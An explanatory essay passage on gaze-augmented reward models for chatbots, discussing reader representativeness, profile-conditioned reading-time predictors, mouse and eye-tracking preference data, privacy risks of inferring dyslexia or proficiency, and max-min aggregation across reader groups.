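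Recording students in 35 languages would still leave out most kinds of reader within each language. Many of MultiplEYE's laboratories are at universities, and the two sessions take about two and a half hours, so most volunteers may well be students. A laboratory can submit recordings of a different population, but Jakobi and colleagues would class them as an "add-on" dataset because they may be harder to compare with the main corpus. If recordings of adults who left school early enter the collection this way, a developer who downloads only the main corpus will miss them.

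Text is also scarce. MultiplEYE's reading session lasts about 90 minutes, including questions, whereas GECO's participants read for six hours. Adding readers doesn't give a predictor new words to learn from. Averaging can also still hide how a small group reads, no matter how diverse the corpus is.

### Telling the predictor who is reading

Developers can avoid averaging across groups by giving the predictor a label *g* for the reader's group as well as the text. It can then learn a separate value for each group:

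*c*(*w*, *g*) = mean time that readers in group *g* spent on word *w*.

The label could be replaced by a profile, such as a vocabulary score and a list of subjects the person knows well.

Simple models of individual reading already exist. For each reader, Frenkel and colleagues fitted equations that relate time on a word to its length, frequency and surprisal. They used the resulting coefficients to estimate how well people knew English, but the same kind of equation can run the other way, from a reader's coefficients to predicted times. Leaving out frequency for brevity, it has the form

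time = *a* + *b* × length + *c* × surprisal.

The coefficients below are invented. In this example, "the" has 3 letters and a surprisal of 2, and "notwithstanding" has 15 letters and a surprisal of 12.

| Reader | *a* | *b* | *c* | "the" | "notwithstanding" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 120 | 8 | 6 | 156 ms | 312 ms |
| Second-language reader | 150 | 14 | 10 | 212 ms | 480 ms |

The second-language reader takes 36% longer to read "the" and 54% longer to read "notwithstanding", so three numbers per person can represent both general slowness and extra difficulty with long or unexpected words. They can represent the pharmacist's ease with "contraindicated" only if the surprisal values also change with the reader, as they did when Škrjanec and Demberg matched language models to students' fields of study.

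In *Reading Does Not Equal Reading*, Reich, Deng and colleagues added second-language readers to the Danish corpus CopCo, then compared and simulated reading across its different groups of readers. Combining work like this with a reward model would be a natural next step, but the published gaze-augmented reward models still use predictors that take no information about the reader.

To write differently for different readers, the chatbot would need the reader's profile as well as a changed predictor, both during training and in use. Suppose the reward model gives an answer one score for the pharmacist and another for a student. Without information about which of them is asking, the chatbot has to write one answer for both, and training pushes it towards whatever scores best across the mixture of profiles.

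Profiles can also be wrong about the person. Vocabulary explained only about a quarter of the variation in total reading time among MECO's readers of English. Labelling the pharmacist a second-language reader might improve predictions for her tenancy agreement but worsen them for her medical questions. Finer profiles would help but need more data, because three traits with three levels each make 27 kinds of reader. OneStopL2's 278 people would provide about ten of each. A model can share what it learns across profiles, as in the equation above, but this requires assuming that the traits combine in a simple way.

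### Recording actual users

Recording the people who use a chatbot avoids having to guess their profiles. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* tested this with the IFLLM dataset, which covers 1,336 questions from 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers picked a topic from Wikipedia and asked at least three questions about it. They either rated one answer at a time or compared two side by side. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse position and used the webcam to estimate where the worker was looking.

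Some workers read an answer steadily to the end, some read part of it and turned back, and some barely read it. Layout also mattered, as workers got through the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one.

The researchers then trained models to predict which of two answers a worker preferred, and used the predictions to train eight small language models with DPO. GPT-4.1 mini scored the finished models' answers from 1 to 10. The text-only model in the table took the answers themselves as input, while the others took summaries of the workers' behaviour and features such as answer length.

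| Information used | Correct preferences | Gain in answer score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze, without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse, without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Gaze and mouse | 64% | 0.19 |

Mouse movements improved accuracy more than gaze did. Adding gaze to them raised accuracy slightly but reduced the gain from training, perhaps because the combined model had learned from errors in the webcam data. Training directly on the workers' stated choices produced a gain of only 0.11. The researchers attribute this partly to the training method, which could give more weight to a model's confident predictions but had no measure of confidence for the workers' choices.

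Mouse tracking may work less well in ordinary use. The instructions encouraged workers to move the mouse wherever they were looking, and they had to move it to scroll through long answers. Ordinary users receive no such instruction, and people on phones have no mouse.

The sample also shows how recording users can narrow the range of readers again. Workers needed a webcam and had to pass a calibration test with a minimum accuracy of 70%, which is harder with a cheap camera. The study began with workers to whom the marketplace had given "master" status, and later admitted others who had at least 10,000 approved tasks. Of the 83 people who took part, the researchers removed 24 after checking how much of the answers they had looked at and how well they had summarised the conversations. These checks were necessary because some workers may have been clicking through for the money, but they can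 also remove people who skim well or find it hard to write a summary in English.

Participation was uneven even among those who passed, with just 27 people completing 80% of the tasks. The researchers asked workers about their background and education but did not report accuracy by group, so the 64% figure could hide large differences between groups. Telling the model which of the five most active workers was responding did not improve its predictions. This is mild evidence against needing a separate model for each person, though five workers are too few to be conclusive.

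A company could recruit readers far more widely than this study did. It would still lack gaze data for answers nobody had read, and it would collect records of how its own customers read.

### What eye movements reveal about a reader

Representing a group of readers can require identifying its members. To treat readers with dyslexia differently, for example, a chatbot has to identify them, and their eye movements may reveal their dyslexia whether or not they want to disclose it. How serious this is depends partly on how well such identification works.

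Proficiency in English is one trait that researchers can estimate. Berzak, Katz and Levy (2018), in *Assessing Language Proficiency from Eye Movements in Reading*, scored learners by how closely their eye movements resembled those of native speakers. If *v* is a learner's list of standardised reading measures and *n* is the average list for native speakers, the score is the cosine similarity

EyeScore = (*v* · *n*) / (‖*v*‖ ‖*n*‖).

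Frenkel and colleagues tested this on 1,265 second-language readers and found correlations of about 0.5 with ordinary English tests. Reading speed alone did nearly as well, at 0.45 to 0.48. A website's operator could therefore use the time someone spent on a page to estimate their English almost as well without a camera.

The scores were also biased towards people whose first language is closer to English. A Dutch speaker could look more proficient than a Turkish speaker who knows English equally well. Frenkel and colleagues propose a correction that worked well in their data but requires knowing people's first languages. Earlier studies they cite inferred first language from eye movements too.

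For other traits, the best comparison comes from *EyeBench*, whose seven tasks use recordings of about 1,500 people. Shubi, Reich and colleagues (2025) hope it will lead to adaptive interfaces and personalised education, so the same inferences that threaten privacy would also let software help people.

Methods that infer readers' traits from their eye movements do relatively well at recognising dyslexia. In EyeBench's *CopCo TYP* results, the best method was 77.7% accurate for people it had not seen before, with readers with and without dyslexia weighted equally. Accuracy fell to 65.6% when the text was also new. The lower figure is more relevant to a chatbot, which writes new text for each user. Expertise was harder to recognise. Averaged over all the tests, none of the twelve more elaborate methods beat EyeBench's simple baseline of reading speed. EyeBench also reports that, in predicting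 scores on a 100-point vocabulary test, the best method reduced the typical error only from 12.5 points to 10.1.

Suppose a company used the dyslexia detector on 1,000 people, 100 of whom have dyslexia, and it was right about 65.6% of each group. It would flag 66 people with dyslexia and 310 without. More than four in five of those flagged would then get answers adapted to a difficulty they don't have, while 34 people with dyslexia would get no adaptation. Shubi and colleagues test predictions from single passages, so accuracy would probably improve if the company combined data from many answers. But better detection would make the privacy problem worse, because the company would hold a fairly reliable guess about a diagnosis the user never mentioned.

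Research datasets involve a similar conflict. A corpus is more useful for representing people if it includes their age, languages and test scores, but those details also make them easier to identify. Eye movements may add to the risk, since Jakobi and colleagues describe them as highly idiosyncratic. The risk seems greatest for languages with few speakers, such as Romansh, where age and language background alone might narrow the possible identities to a handful of people.

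Much of the conflict disappears if developers learn about groups from volunteers and let users state their own needs. People with dyslexia can agree to be recorded without the chatbot having to detect dyslexia in anyone else. The pharmacist can ask for plain English in one conversation and technical language in the next. Her request reveals less about her than a recording of her eyes would, and it is a better guide to what she wants. But users need to know that they can ask, and to notice when an answer has confused them.

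### Choosing one answer for several groups

Developers can also take several groups into account without identifying any user. They could train a reward model for each group on volunteers' recordings and preferences, then combine the scores. They could choose the response with the highest average score or, to give priority to the worst-off group, the response whose lowest group score is highest, a rule often called max-min.

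The table gives invented scores for the two earlier answers about medicines, in which A says "contraindicated" and B says "do not take these together".

| Answer | Native readers | Second-language readers | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

A has the higher average, but max-min selects B. If the developer weighted the average by the number of users in each group, B would have the higher average once second-language readers made up more than two thirds of users. Max-min ignores group size, which protects small groups but can impose a large loss on many people for a small gain to a few.

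Applying max-min to ordinary reward models poses a technical problem because their predictions depend only on the gap between two rewards. Adding 1 to both second-language scores would leave that group's predicted preferences unchanged but raise its scores to 1.4 for A and 1.8 for B. The lowest scores across groups would then be 1.4 for A and 1.2 for B, so max-min would switch to A. The average would still favour A.

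Max-min needs scores with a common zero. Developers could measure each group's improvement over the same earlier answer, but this would overlook a group that was badly served to begin with. A comprehension test would be better because a score of 60% means something similar for everyone who takes it, but it would cost much more than collecting preferences.

Noise is another difficulty, especially when there are many small groups. Suppose ten groups all have the same true score, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 0.46 too low on average, compared with 0.17 for two groups. Training could then focus on whichever group scored worst by chance. Larger samples or merged groups would reduce the error, but merging can hide the people the rule was meant to protect.

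Max-min could narrow the gap between the pharmacist's answers and the students', but it would not guarantee her better answers. If readers with limited schooling score lowest, their needs will determine the choice instead of hers. Someone also has to decide which groups count, and users could reasonably expect a say in that.

### Reporting the readers, or leaving gaze out

The easiest response is to describe the readers accurately. The online table that Jakobi and colleagues maintain has columns for participants' ages, first languages, reading instructions and exclusion rules. Not every dataset supplies all of this, but a developer could publish whatever is known alongside the model. For GazeReward's smaller predictor, the first step would be to clarify how many readers it is based on.

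To improve the chatbot's answers, developers would need to go beyond a description, test the predictor on each group of readers and act on the results. OneStop and OneStopL2 allow a fair comparison, because native and second-language readers saw the same passages. The test should rescale reading times first, so that uniform slowness doesn't count as an error. It should also use equal numbers of readers from each group, because averages from a smaller group are noisier and would make the predictor look worse for that group even if it weren't. If the predictor still fitted second-language readers badly, developers could retrain it, or check whether the finished chatbot's answers were harder for those readers to understand.

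Another option is to drop gaze data, but this would lose whatever accuracy the data adds and any help it gives weaker readers. Complaints about unrepresentative raters would remain.

A compromise is to replace predicted reading times with word length and frequency, which require no eye recordings. If accuracy held up, developers would avoid the cost of recording readers and the risk to their privacy. But word frequency depends on whose reading is counted, since a word like "contraindicated" is rare in most English text but common in what pharmacists read.
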